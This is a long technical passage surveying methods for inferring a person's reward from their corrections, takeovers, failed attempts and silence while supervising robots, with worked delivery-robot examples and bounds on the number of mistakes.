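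Suppose a door near the dock leads to a shortcut and is unlocked at random half the time. The best possible run is worth 0.9 when the door is unlocked and 0.2 when it is locked. When the door is unlocked, the robot makes a small error beyond it, so its run is worth 0.8. The owner can spot this error only in those runs, so every flagged run is worth 0.8. If the owner then demonstrates from the dock, the door is locked half the time, and the demonstrations are worth 0.55 on average. A learner that assumes demonstrations are better than flagged runs would rule out the true reward, because under that reward the demonstrations are worth less.

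Amin and colleagues avoid both problems by having the person start from the state where the agent erred. In the example, the door is then already open, so the owner's run is worth 0.9 and the robot's is worth 0.8. Every recording also concerns the error. The learner treats the correction as a new task that starts in that state. The person continues for a fixed number of steps, chosen so that discounting makes any later rewards negligible, which takes 48 steps if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues' limit on the total number of mistakes, explained in a later section, relies on this procedure.

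HI-IRL only partly follows this advice. Pan and colleagues have the person demonstrate the failed subtask from its first state, which keeps the recording closer to the failure than a full demonstration would. But if the agent got stuck halfway through a long subtask, the person may take a different path and never reach that point.

The agent may also err before the failure is visible. The delivery robot errs at the dock, when it turns towards the rug. Once it is on the rug, it can only continue into the side room, so its next move is optimal. If the owner takes over on seeing the wheels on the rug and steers the robot to the desk, none of the owner's steering choices reveals a dislike of the rug. The only evidence is the timing of the takeover, which an algorithm discards if it treats the recording as an ordinary demonstration. To record the informative choice, someone has to put the robot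 back at the dock. In a simulator that only means restoring an earlier state, but with a physical robot it may be slow or impossible.

### When people take over

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot in practice and how well they then perform. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps of robot or human control), about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, rewarding only success, and used its value estimates as V∗ and Q∗ to score what the robot and the participants did.

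The robot's individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. What differed was its recent progress, which Teegavarapu and colleagues measure as the change in V∗ over several steps. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in value, and this held for every participant and task. Their model of takeovers uses this measure:

P(takeover at time t) = α if V∗(sₜ) − V∗(sₜ₋ₕ) < δ, and a different constant otherwise

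A lookback of h = 9 steps and a threshold of δ = −0.158 fit the human data best. Because the threshold is negative, the value has to fall to meet it, so a robot that merely stands still doesn't trigger a correction. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward only for success, a fall of 0.158 is roughly equivalent to going from 50 steps away from success to 80. The fitted model therefore responds mainly to setbacks, such as dropping an object, even though Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the trigger as stalled progress.

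The progress model only partly explains when people take over. On held-out data, 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted were real, and it predicted 60.6 per cent of the real ones. The figures were 11.4 and 44.9 per cent for a model based on single bad actions, and about 8.4 per cent on both measures for random guessing. The progress model also reproduced the ranking of six learning algorithms supervised by real people. This match makes it useful for testing algorithms in simulation, which was its purpose, but doesn't show that it can explain any particular takeover.

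Two features of the study may have made single actions look less important than they are. In long tasks with a reward only for success, one poor action usually wastes a few steps at most, as when the robot waits in the hall, so a person has little to react to. The paper also says that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

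Other studies suggest that the trigger depends on the person and the task. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices reported relying on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or wasn't progressing. Experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that drivers were more likely to take over from an assistance system when the car ahead loomed faster than a model of their manual braking predicted, though the study doesn't establish that this caused the takeover.

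A takeover is therefore better evidence for inferring a reward from the preceding stretch of behaviour than from the last action. The mistake may have happened several steps earlier, which is another reason to rewind before recording a correction. A takeover prompted by slow progress is evidence of little more than the person's wish to see the task finished, which was probably known already. The study's reference values measured only progress towards success, so the study can't be used to tell whether people would react as readily to a robot that progressed quickly in a way they disliked.

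The timing of a takeover can still be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot infer the person's goal from the first moments of a physical correction, but added little when the robot was learning precise constraints. They also cite their earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. An early takeover may therefore reflect the person's opinion of the robot as well as dislike of what it was doing.

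### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best action, so an optimal action scores 1. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it began.

People may do worse in takeovers because they start from an awkward position the robot created, with little time to prepare. The reference values also reward only reaching the goal quickly, so a participant who moved slowly to be careful would score badly. A learner still shouldn't assume that a correction is as reliable as a full demonstration. It also can't assume that each corrective action improves on the robot's, since the human action had the higher value in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. A model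 of the person should allow for more error during takeovers, and a later section explains what happens to the learned reward when it doesn't.

People also sometimes steered towards a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned. In the states where participants had intervened, the final policy preferred other actions, and the reference gave these values at least as high as those of the participants' actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to tasks with several valid solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Clumsy corrections would produce the same gap in value, so the gap alone doesn't establish their explanation. In support, they note that the participants and the final policy both had high success rates, of about 70 to 80 per cent.

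A takeover may not mean that the robot's approach was worse. A person who sees the robot fumble a grasp from the left may take over and grasp from the right out of habit. A learner that treats the correction as a preference would penalise all grasps from the left, including good ones. One way to check is to show the person a competent grasp from the left, starting from the same state, and see whether they still take over.

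## Fitting a reward to corrections, failed attempts and silence

A person who watches an agent attempt a task can provide three kinds of evidence about their reward. A correction shows a path the person prefers. The failure that prompted it shows that the agent's path lost more reward than the tolerance allows. If the person watches a stretch and lets the agent continue, their silence suggests that the agent lost little or no reward there. Ordinary IRL learns only from the demonstrations, so it ignores the failure and the silence.

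### How each kind of evidence narrows the feasible set

Let w be the reward vector, ηᴴ the occupancy vector of the person's correction, ηᴬ that of the agent's attempt, and η that of any path available from the same starting state. For now, assume that the person corrects optimally and counts a failure exactly when the agent loses more than ε. The reward then has to satisfy these inequalities:

| Evidence | Inequality |
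|---|---|
| Correction | w · ηᴴ ≥ w · η for every available path |
| Failure | w · ηᴴ − w · ηᴬ > ε |
| Silence | w · η − w · ηᴬ ≤ ε for every available path |

Each inequality is linear in w, so the rewards that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. The feasible set consists of the rewards that lie in all the half-spaces.

Amin and colleagues' algorithm updates the feasible set only after a mistake, so it does not use silence. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang derive half-spaces from the conditions for a policy to be optimal. They use these to include failed demonstrations in Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each possible reward.

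### A floor with carpet and vases

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step, and the owner adds a penalty of c for each carpet tile it crosses and v for each vase it passes. The feasible set starts as all pairs (c, v) with both values between 0 and 10, which is a square with an area of 100. The true values are c = 3 and v = 4, and the tolerance is ε = 1. The robot first plans with c and v set to zero, so it takes the shortest route.

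In the first subtask, the robot can take 4 steps that cross 2 carpet tiles, or 8 steps over clear floor. The total penalty is 4 + 2c = 10 for the carpet route and 8 for the clear route, so the robot fails by taking the carpet route, which adds 2 to its penalty. In the second subtask, it can take 3 steps past a vase or 9 clear steps. The vase route has a total penalty of 3 + v = 7, so the robot is right to take it and the owner stays silent.

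The owner corrects the first subtask by demonstrating the clear route, which implies 8 ≤ 4 + 2c, so c is at least 2. The failure implies that the robot lost more than 1, which raises the lower bound to c > 2.5. Silence in the second subtask implies that the vase route costs at most 1 more than the clear one, so 3 + v ≤ 10 and v is at most 7. A full demonstration would have shown the owner choosing the vase route, which implies 3 + v ≤ 9, so v is at most 6.

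In a third task, the robot chooses between 3 steps past a vase and 5 clear steps. A robot that still assumes v = 0 passes the vase and incurs a total penalty of 7, which is 2 more than on the clear route. The owner's correction implies v ≥ 2, and the failure raises the lower bound to v > 3.

| Evidence used | After two subtasks | Area | After the third task | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted demonstrations alone | c ≥ 2 | 80 | c ≥ 2, v ≥ 2 | 64 |
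| The same, with failure margins | c > 2.5 | 75 | c > 2.5, v > 3 | 52.5 |
| The same, with margins and silence | c > 2.5, v ≤ 7 | 52.5 | c > 2.5, 3 < v ≤ 7 | 30 |
| Full demonstrations alone | c ≥ 2, v ≤ 6 | 48 | c ≥ 2, 2 ≤ v ≤ 6 | 32 |

After two subtasks, the targeted demonstration alone leaves the vase penalty completely unknown. Adding the failure margin and silence brings the area close to that left by full demonstrations. After the third task, the failure-based evidence leaves a slightly smaller area than full demonstrations, because a failure gives information about the strength of a preference as well as its direction. An owner who gave full demonstrations after watching the same failures would also provide this information, which would reduce the areas to 45 and 22.5.

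The third task also shows why it matters which feasible value of v the robot assumes. Even full demonstrations of the first two subtasks are consistent with v = 0, because the owner's choice of the vase route only sets an upper limit on the penalty. A robot that instead assumed the middle of the range left by silence, v = 3.5, would take the clear route in the third task and avoid the failure. It would also learn less from that task, because the owner's silence would imply only that v is at least 1, whereas the failure implies that v is above 3.

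#### The role of the tolerance

A higher tolerance makes each failure more informative and each silence less informative. With a tolerance close to zero, the corrections, failures and silence from the first two subtasks leave almost the same set as full demonstrations. If ε = 2, the owner also accepts the carpet route, and silence on both subtasks leaves c ≤ 3 and v ≤ 8. The feasible set then has an area of only 24, but a small set doesn't guarantee better behaviour. This one still includes c = 0, so the robot has no reason to stop crossing the carpet.

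The learner also needs to know the tolerance. If it assumed ε = 2.5 when the true value was 1, it would infer from the first failure that c > 3.25 and rule out the true reward. If it assumes too low a tolerance, silence can also lead it to rule out the true reward, because it concludes that a loss the owner accepted could not have occurred.

#### Failures without corrections

A failure is harder to use if the owner only presses a stop button. Suppose the first subtask also had a 5-step route past a vase. Stopping the robot on the carpet would show that at least one of the other routes was better by more than 1, but not which one. The penalties would have to satisfy c > 2.5, 2c − v > 2, or both, and the set of rewards that do so is not a half-space. A demonstration of the clear route resolves the uncertainty. It also implies that v is at least 3, because the owner chose the clear route over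 the vase route.

### Pushing the agent away from failed attempts

Another approach treats failed attempts as examples of behaviour to avoid, and needs no tolerance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum causal entropy IRL to do this, and HI-IRL uses a version of that method with a neural network.

The reward has two sets of weights, w⁺ for successes and w⁻ for failures, and equals (w⁺ + w⁻) · φ. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average feature counts in the successful and failed runs. Let μ(π) be the counts that the current policy produces, calculated in each line below from the starting states of the runs in that line. Each round of fitting makes two updates:

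w⁺ ← w⁺ + α(μ⁺ − μ(π))

w⁻ = (μ(π) − μ⁻) / λ

The update to w⁺ is the usual one, with step size α. The update to w⁻ rewards the policy for differing from the failed runs. If the policy shows less of a feature than the failed runs did, that feature gets a negative weight, which encourages the policy to show even less of it.

The number λ controls how much the failures count. The algorithm starts with a large λ, which makes the failures almost irrelevant, and lowers it each round down to a floor. Without this gradual decrease, the fit can oscillate, because w⁻ jumps to its new value while w⁺ moves in small steps. Osa and colleagues describe the procedure as finding good weights for the successes before concentrating on the failures.

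#### When a failed attempt was mostly good

A failed run may be wrong throughout, or right except for one feature. Shiarlis and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which can mislead the algorithm when the current policy is worse than the failed run in some respect. Suppose the earlier delivery robot crosses the rug and reaches the desk, and the owner marks the whole run as a failure. Early in learning, the robot's policy takes the rug route half the time and waits forever in the hall the other half. The table uses the discounted counts from the original example.

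| | Hall | Rug | Side room | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Early policy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| λw⁻ under the early policy | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.045 | −0.405 |
| λw⁻ once the robot takes the hall route | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The failed run reached the desk more often than the early policy does, so the failure weights penalise the desk about eight times as heavily as the rug. If the owner never demonstrates a successful run, this error grows. The robot visits the desk less, which makes its behaviour differ even more from the failed run, so the desk's weight falls further.

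A successful demonstration through the hall corrects the problem. As w⁺ brings the policy closer to the demonstration, the robot reaches the desk at least as often as the failed run did, and the penalty on the desk disappears. Shiarlis and colleagues make this general argument about partial failures. If successes and failures share a feature, matching the successes also brings the policy close to the failures on that feature, so the feature's failure weight shrinks. Like ordinary IRL, the method still can't separate the rug from the side room.

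#### What the experiments tested

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They generated the failures from a separate reward for hitting the obstacle. In the first of three scenarios, the successes reached the target and avoided the obstacle. In the second, the failures also headed for the target, so they were partly good. In the third, the successes headed for the target but ignored the obstacle, so the failures were the only evidence that hitting it was bad.

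In all three cases, the method scored higher than ordinary IRL on the reward behind the successful demonstrations. When the failed demonstrations were partly good, the robot still headed for the target. When the successful demonstrations were given without regard to the obstacle, the robot avoided it better than in those demonstrations.

Shiarlis and colleagues also tested their method on data from a physical robot, using 47 expert trajectories and 59 failed ones. For safety, they collected the failures in a simulator, where they deliberately made the robot drive into people, follow them or stand too close. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to each set of trajectories and treated those rewards as the truth. Their method again beat ordinary IRL on the reward fitted to the expert trajectories.

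Deliberate failures are easier to learn from than the failures of an agent that is trying to succeed. Such an agent's failed attempts are usually partly good, because it is already following a reward fitted to earlier demonstrations.

#### When failed attempts add nothing

In this formulation, failures don't change the final policy if they have the same distribution of starting states and the same features as the successes, and the fit continues until the policy matches the successes exactly. That match determines the policy's feature counts, and the maximum-entropy principle selects a single policy with those counts. An opposite change in w⁺ offsets any change in w⁻.

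In the navigation scenarios, both sets of runs appear to come from the same five starting states, and fitting lasted 60 iterations, so the advantage over ordinary IRL may come partly from faster fitting. Targeted demonstrations may also weaken the effect of failed attempts, because each correction in HI-IRL starts where the failed subtask did. Failure margins don't have this limitation. In the carpet example, the failure raised the lower limit on c from 2 to 2.5 even though the correction started from the same state as the failure.

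#### Locating the fault within a failed run

One response to partly good failures is to penalise some states more than others. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, assume that a failed run ends in a trap, a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, and that later states are more likely to be traps. In a run of T steps, they give the state at step t the weight

ω(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1))ᵗ

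where α now controls how sharply the weight rises. With α = 0.5 and T = 10, the weight is about 0.004 at the first step, 0.33 at the fifth and 1 at the last. A neural network then learns to predict a reward of ω(t) for states in successful runs and −ω(t) for states in failed ones.

This suits a robot that pushes an object off a table, because the mistake comes near the end and can't be undone. It doesn't suit the delivery robot, whose mistake comes at the start, so if the owner marks the rug run as a failure, the largest penalty falls on the desk. Li and colleagues report better results than competing methods across eight simulated benchmarks, but they didn't compare against the method of Shiarlis and colleagues.

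Dividing the task into subtasks is a simpler way to locate the fault. In the carpet example, labelling the whole run a failure would also penalise passing the vase, which was the right choice. HI-IRL labels only the failed subtask.

### Learning from silence when people miss things

The silence inequality assumes that the person notices every failure, so a single missed failure can make it wrong. If the owner looks away in the third task while the robot passes the vase, the learner would infer that v is at most 3 and permanently rule out the true value of 4.

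Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, avoid this by penalising violated constraints instead of ruling rewards out. Their method learns a score Q(s, a) for each action, with higher scores for worse actions, and a threshold B that separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The fit tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions during silence
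- Q(s, a) > B for its actions shortly before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) if the person chose a over a′ during a takeover

The penalty grows with the size of the violation, so other data can outweigh an occasional mistaken silence. The second condition covers several steps because the fault may have begun before the person reacted. In the driving experiments, it covered the last 15 steps before a takeover, which was how far ahead the robot's controller planned.

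Spencer and colleagues compared their method, which also learns from silence, with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the person's actions during takeovers. On a small physical car learning to turn right without collisions, HG-DAgger needed less data. It used 223 steps of human control and 560 steps in total, compared with 311 and 1,120 for their method. But it learned to weave, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for their method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the corrections, which were mostly abrupt recoveries. The periods of silence gave their method examples of ordinary driving that the person found acceptable.

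In simulation, using silence also reduced the amount of data needed, but the benefit depended on the supervisor. A supervisor who took over too readily gave more demonstrations than necessary and kept the robot from visiting varied states. One who rarely took over gave the robot too little to learn from. In a separate racing simulation, the supervisor was a neural network that often scored similar-looking states very differently, which limited how well the robot could learn.

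Spencer and colleagues want the learned score only to separate acceptable actions from bad ones well enough to avoid takeovers. The score isn't a reward function, and it doesn't have to equal an action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, as a true value function would. A later section examines this weaker aim.

### Modelling the decision to take over

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead estimate how likely a person is to take over in each state. In their model, the person has an action a in mind, which they choose as a Boltzmann-rational expert would. They also have a mental model of the robot, π̂, which gives the probability of each action a′ that the robot might take next. They have to decide before they see what the robot does. The probability that they take over is

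P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q∗(s, a) − E[Q∗(s, a′)] − κ)

The expectation is over the robot's possible actions under π̂, and κ is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Takeovers become likely when the person expects their own action to be better than the robot's by more than κ, so κ acts much like the tolerance ε.

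Applying this formula to whole routes turns the sharp limit in the vase example into a gradual one. Suppose κ = 1 and the owner would take the best route and predicts the robot's route correctly. In the second subtask, the probability of silence is 0.84 if v is 6 or less, 0.5 if v = 7, 0.16 if v = 8 and 0.02 if v = 9. If the owner misses the fault in the third task, the true value, v = 4, becomes less plausible, but the learner doesn't rule it out.

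#### From values to a policy

Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to learn a policy without fitting a reward. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

This lets them replace the values in the takeover formula with the person's policy. They train one neural network for that policy and another for the mental model. For tasks with continuous actions, half of the training objective measures how well the networks predict when the person takes over, and the other half how well the policy predicts what the person then does. The policy can therefore learn from silence without having to copy every action the person allowed.

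To learn a reward, a researcher could calculate Q∗ from a candidate reward and use the same formula to score how well that candidate explains the takeovers and silences. Korkmaz and Bıyık didn't test this, so their results show only whether the model helps an agent act well.

#### How well the model works

In four simulated tasks, MILE performed best or tied for best. Korkmaz and Bıyık also trained it over repeated rounds in two of these tasks, and within ten rounds it matched the success rate of the correcting expert. However, the simulated expert used MILE's own intervention model to decide when to take over, so these tests show how well the method works when its assumptions about takeovers are correct.

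The physical experiment is a better test of those assumptions. A person supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole with very little clearance. The initial policy couldn't complete the task. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the other methods improved little. In a separate study of the same task, ten participants intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicted silence and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

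The weight given to silence depends on settings that the researchers chose for each task. For the physical robot, they set κ to 70 and the standard deviation of the normal distribution to 100. With these values, the model predicts a takeover about 24 per cent of the time even when the person expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would, so any single takeover or silence is fairly weak evidence.

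Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the model uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues supports this concern, since takeovers there tended to follow a decline over several steps. The model also assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do. If the robot makes a mistake the person didn't expect, they may stay silent, and the learner would wrongly treat the silence as approval.

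Counting every silent step separately can make such errors much worse. In the third task, a single silence multiplies the odds of v = 0 over v = 4 by about five. If the learner treated ten such silences as independent, it would multiply the odds by more than ten million, even if all ten came from one moment when the owner was looking away. It is safer to count an uninterrupted stretch of silence as one observation, and to count it only when there is some evidence that the person was watching.

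## How many failures it takes, and when they identify the reward

Each correction removes part of the feasible set. Amin and colleagues give a limit on how many corrections it takes before an agent stops failing when it faces a long series of different tasks. The limit holds whatever the tasks are, but an agent can stop failing long before it knows the person's reward.

### A series of tasks with one underlying reward

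Amin and colleagues call their problem repeated IRL. Each task has its own environment and its own task reward R, and the agent knows both. The person also has a reward w, which is the same in every task and which the agent doesn't know. The agent should maximise w + R. In their driving example, R rewards parallel parking and w covers courtesy to other drivers, so a car that parks neatly but boxes in its neighbours scores well on R but poorly on w.

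The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses more than ε, it fails the value test described earlier. This counts as a mistake, and the person reveals the occupancy vector of an optimal policy. An adversary may choose each task after seeing everything the agent has done so far.

Every entry of w lies between −1 and 1. Adding the same constant to every state's reward changes nothing, so one reference state's reward is set to zero, and the number of unknown rewards, d, is one less than the number of states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead.

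The delivery robot fits this setting if we divide all its rewards by 5. The owner's underlying reward is then −1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, and the task reward is 0.2 for each step at the desk. To keep d at 2, suppose the robot already knows that the owner is neutral about every state except possibly the rug and the side room.

### How a mistake cuts the feasible set

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every reward it has not ruled out. Its estimate of w is the ellipsoid's centre, c. At the start, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, the smallest that contains all the allowed rewards. For each task, the agent plans the best policy for c + R. After a mistake, the algorithm cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, discards one half, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other. If the person gives no demonstration, the ellipsoid doesn't change.

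To see which half to keep, let ηᴴ be the occupancy vector of the correction and ηᴬ that of the agent's policy. The agent made a mistake, so

(w + R) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) > ε

The agent chose the best policy for c + R, so by its own estimate the correction is no better:

(c + R) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(w − c) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) > ε

The algorithm keeps every candidate u for which (u − c) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) is at least zero, and the true reward is always among them. The task reward cancels out of this condition, so corrections from quite different tasks can narrow the same set.

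Suppose the robot starts on the rearranged plan, where the rug leads straight to the desk and the hall leads there through the side room. Its first estimate is zero for both unknowns, so it takes the shorter route over the rug. The loss is 0.082, which counts as a mistake if ε = 0.05, so the owner demonstrates the route through the hall. This route has 0.1 less discounted time on the rug than the robot's and 0.09 more in the side room. The new centre is about −0.35 for the rug and +0.32 for the side room. Both numbers are wrong because the algorithm cannot determine whether the owner was avoiding the rug or seeking out the side room, but the robot still takes the right route on both floor plans with these estimates.

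The algorithm did not use all the information in the correction. If it had used the failure margin described earlier, it would have cut beyond the centre of the ellipsoid and removed more than half of it, but Amin and colleagues use the margin only in their proof.

### Counting the mistakes

The proof compares how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can become. Each cut multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is about 0.85 for d = 2 and 0.96 for d = 10. The volume falls by much less than half because the new ellipsoid extends beyond the half of the old ellipsoid that it has to contain.

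The shrinking has to stop because no cut can remove a candidate very close to the true reward w. Any candidate u that the algorithm removes satisfies (u − c) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) < 0. Combined with the inequality for w, this gives (w − u) · (ηᴴ − ηᴬ) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of ηᴴ − ηᴬ sum to at most 2, so u must differ from w by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. Every candidate within ε/2 of w in all entries therefore remains, and these candidates contain a ball of radius ε/4 even if w is at a corner of the allowed range.

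The volume therefore starts at that of a ball of radius √d and never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio between them is (4√d/ε)^d. If M is the number of mistakes, taking logarithms gives M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), and so

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 48 mistakes for d = 2 and 1,065 for d = 10. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the second figure only to 1,571. For the smallest grid world that Pan and colleagues used, with 144 cells and a separate reward for each, the limit is about 254,000. A limit that high is of little practical use, and the guarantee doesn't cover their fitting method. Describing the reward with a few features lowers the limit far more than relaxing the tolerance does.

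The limit is also higher than necessary. For d = 2, using the exact shrinkage factor of 0.77 lowers it from 48 to about 30, with the same starting and final volumes.

The argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its current reward estimate; a later section deals with planners that don't. It also assumes optimal corrections, but the cut keeps the true reward as long as the correction is better than the agent's attempt. If the correction is worse, the cut may remove the true reward, and the algorithm cannot restore it. This is a serious risk with real takeovers, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they often don't improve on the robot's actions.

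#### When the person demonstrates a single run

Because a single run depends partly on luck, the version of the algorithm for single runs collects a batch of corrections, each starting where the agent erred, before making one cut. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is then at most of order

(d²/ε²) log(d/(δε))

The factor 1/ε² comes from the batches. It equals 100 when ε = 0.1, before any constants. The agent's estimate doesn't change while a batch fills, so the person may have to correct the same error repeatedly. Batches are unnecessary in a building like the robot's, where actions have deterministic outcomes and a single long run shows the whole occupancy vector.

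### How close the limit is to the best possible

Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their construction, the agent repeatedly chooses between an option worth zero and one that depends on a single unknown reward. The adversary sets the task reward so that, given everything the agent has learned, the second option is equally likely to be better or worse. Any agent then errs about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for one unknown. The construction forces at least (d/4)⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋ mistakes on average, which is 5 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, far below the upper bound of 1,065.

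Research on online inverse linear optimisation narrows the gap when there are many unknowns. In every round of that problem, a learner recommends one option from a menu and then sees which one an expert would have chosen. The aim is to limit the learner's total loss. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that the expected total can stay within a constant multiple of √d however many rounds there are, and that no learner can improve on that order. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then achieved the same order with an algorithm that is practical to compute. Its total loss stays below 12.75√d when the reward vector and all the options have length at most 1.

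Each failure adds more than ε to the total loss, so a limit on total loss also limits the number of failures. The learner can ignore tasks where it receives no demonstration, since the guarantee holds for any sequence of corrections, and the task reward cancels as before. In repeated IRL the reward vector can have length √d, so the limit on total loss rises to 12.75d and the number of failures stays below 12.75d/ε.

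| Unknown rewards d | Tolerance ε | Most failures, ellipsoid algorithm | Most failures, from total loss | Unavoidable in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 48 | 255 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 1,275 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 12,750 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,000 | 12,750 | 50 |

The newer result is better when there are many unknowns and the tolerance is loose, and worse when the tolerance is strict. Gupta and colleagues' proof also allows for an imperfect expert, as long as each of the expert's choices is at least as good as the learner's. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper in the same line of work, gives a guarantee for experts who sometimes choose worse than the learner, though it weakens with the square root of the expert's cumulative loss.

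Sakaue points out that a limit on total loss doesn't guarantee a finite number of suboptimal recommendations, because ever smaller errors could continue forever. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the number is finite when the options are integer-valued, but occupancy vectors aren't integer-valued. A person who tolerates small errors never corrects them, so they can remain in the learned reward indefinitely.

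### Why few mistakes don't identify the reward

After its one mistake, the robot estimates that the rug is worth −0.35 and the side room 0.32. If every later delivery uses one of the two floor plans, it will never make another mistake and never learn that the true values are −1 and 0. If a new task instead gives a reward of 0.2 per step for waiting in the hall, the robot will wait in the side room, lose 0.2, and receive a correction that lowers its estimate for that room.

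Likewise, the limit on mistakes guarantees that the agent won't make more than 48, but an agent that has made only one may have faced easy tasks.

Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause another mistake, however the agent breaks ties, then every entry of c is within ε of the true value. If the estimate for some state were off by more than ε, a task with reward R = −c could cause another mistake, because the agent would value every option at zero. Given a choice between staying forever in that state and staying forever in the reference state, the agent would consider them equal and might choose the one that is worse by more than ε.

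The condition covers every possible task, including artificial ones like this, so a long record without failures doesn't show that it holds. The tolerance ε also limits the accuracy, because corrections stop once every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth. At that point the agent can no longer lose more than ε on any task.

### Letting the learner choose the tasks

If the agent can choose both the environment and the task reward, it can identify w quickly. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which each state offers two actions, staying there forever or moving permanently to the reference state. The starting state is random, and the person demonstrates what to do from every state. If the person stays in a state with a task reward of −0.5, that state's underlying reward must be at least 0.5. The agent then adjusts the task reward for each state and requests another demonstration, which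 halves the range of every unknown at once. Four demonstrations bring all the estimates within 0.1 of the true values, whether there are 2 unknowns or 100.

The difference from 1,065 mistakes is smaller than it looks, because these demonstrations are much larger. With ten unknowns, each demonstration contains ten separate decisions, so four contain 40, while a correction after a failure may contain only one. The person also demonstrates in every task here, whether or not the agent would have failed.

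Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify the reward without using task rewards, by changing only the transition probabilities. The learner first finds the person's favourite and least favourite states by offering choices between pairs of states. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the person is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes. The procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. It recovers the reward only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, because there is no known task reward to fix the units.

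Amin and Singh call this harmless ambiguity representational and distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which a different environment could resolve. When the learner can choose only from a limited set of environments, their algorithm picks the one that removes the largest volume of feasible rewards in the worst case. To do about as well as the best possible plan with n environments, the algorithm needs n times a logarithmic factor.

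The test used a simulated agent in a 10×10 maze, where the learner could place the walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In each maze, the learner saw the agent's complete policy, which is what it would do in every cell. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell was above 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings tried. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, it was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. Random variety provided most of the benefit, which is encouraging for an agent whose tasks vary without anyone planning them. But a person correcting one failure reveals far less than a complete policy.

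### When the environment is fixed

Often nobody can rebuild the environment, but the agent can still vary the task reward, for example by offering a bonus for one room. What it can then learn depends on how much its available policies differ.

Write the occupancy vectors of K policies as the columns of a matrix and subtract their average from each column. The *spread* is the d-th largest singular value of the result. Roughly, it measures how much the policies differ in the direction in which they differ least. If the spread is positive, Amin and colleagues show that after a number of tasks of order d² log(d/ε), the error in every entry can be at most

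ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

#### The invisible direction

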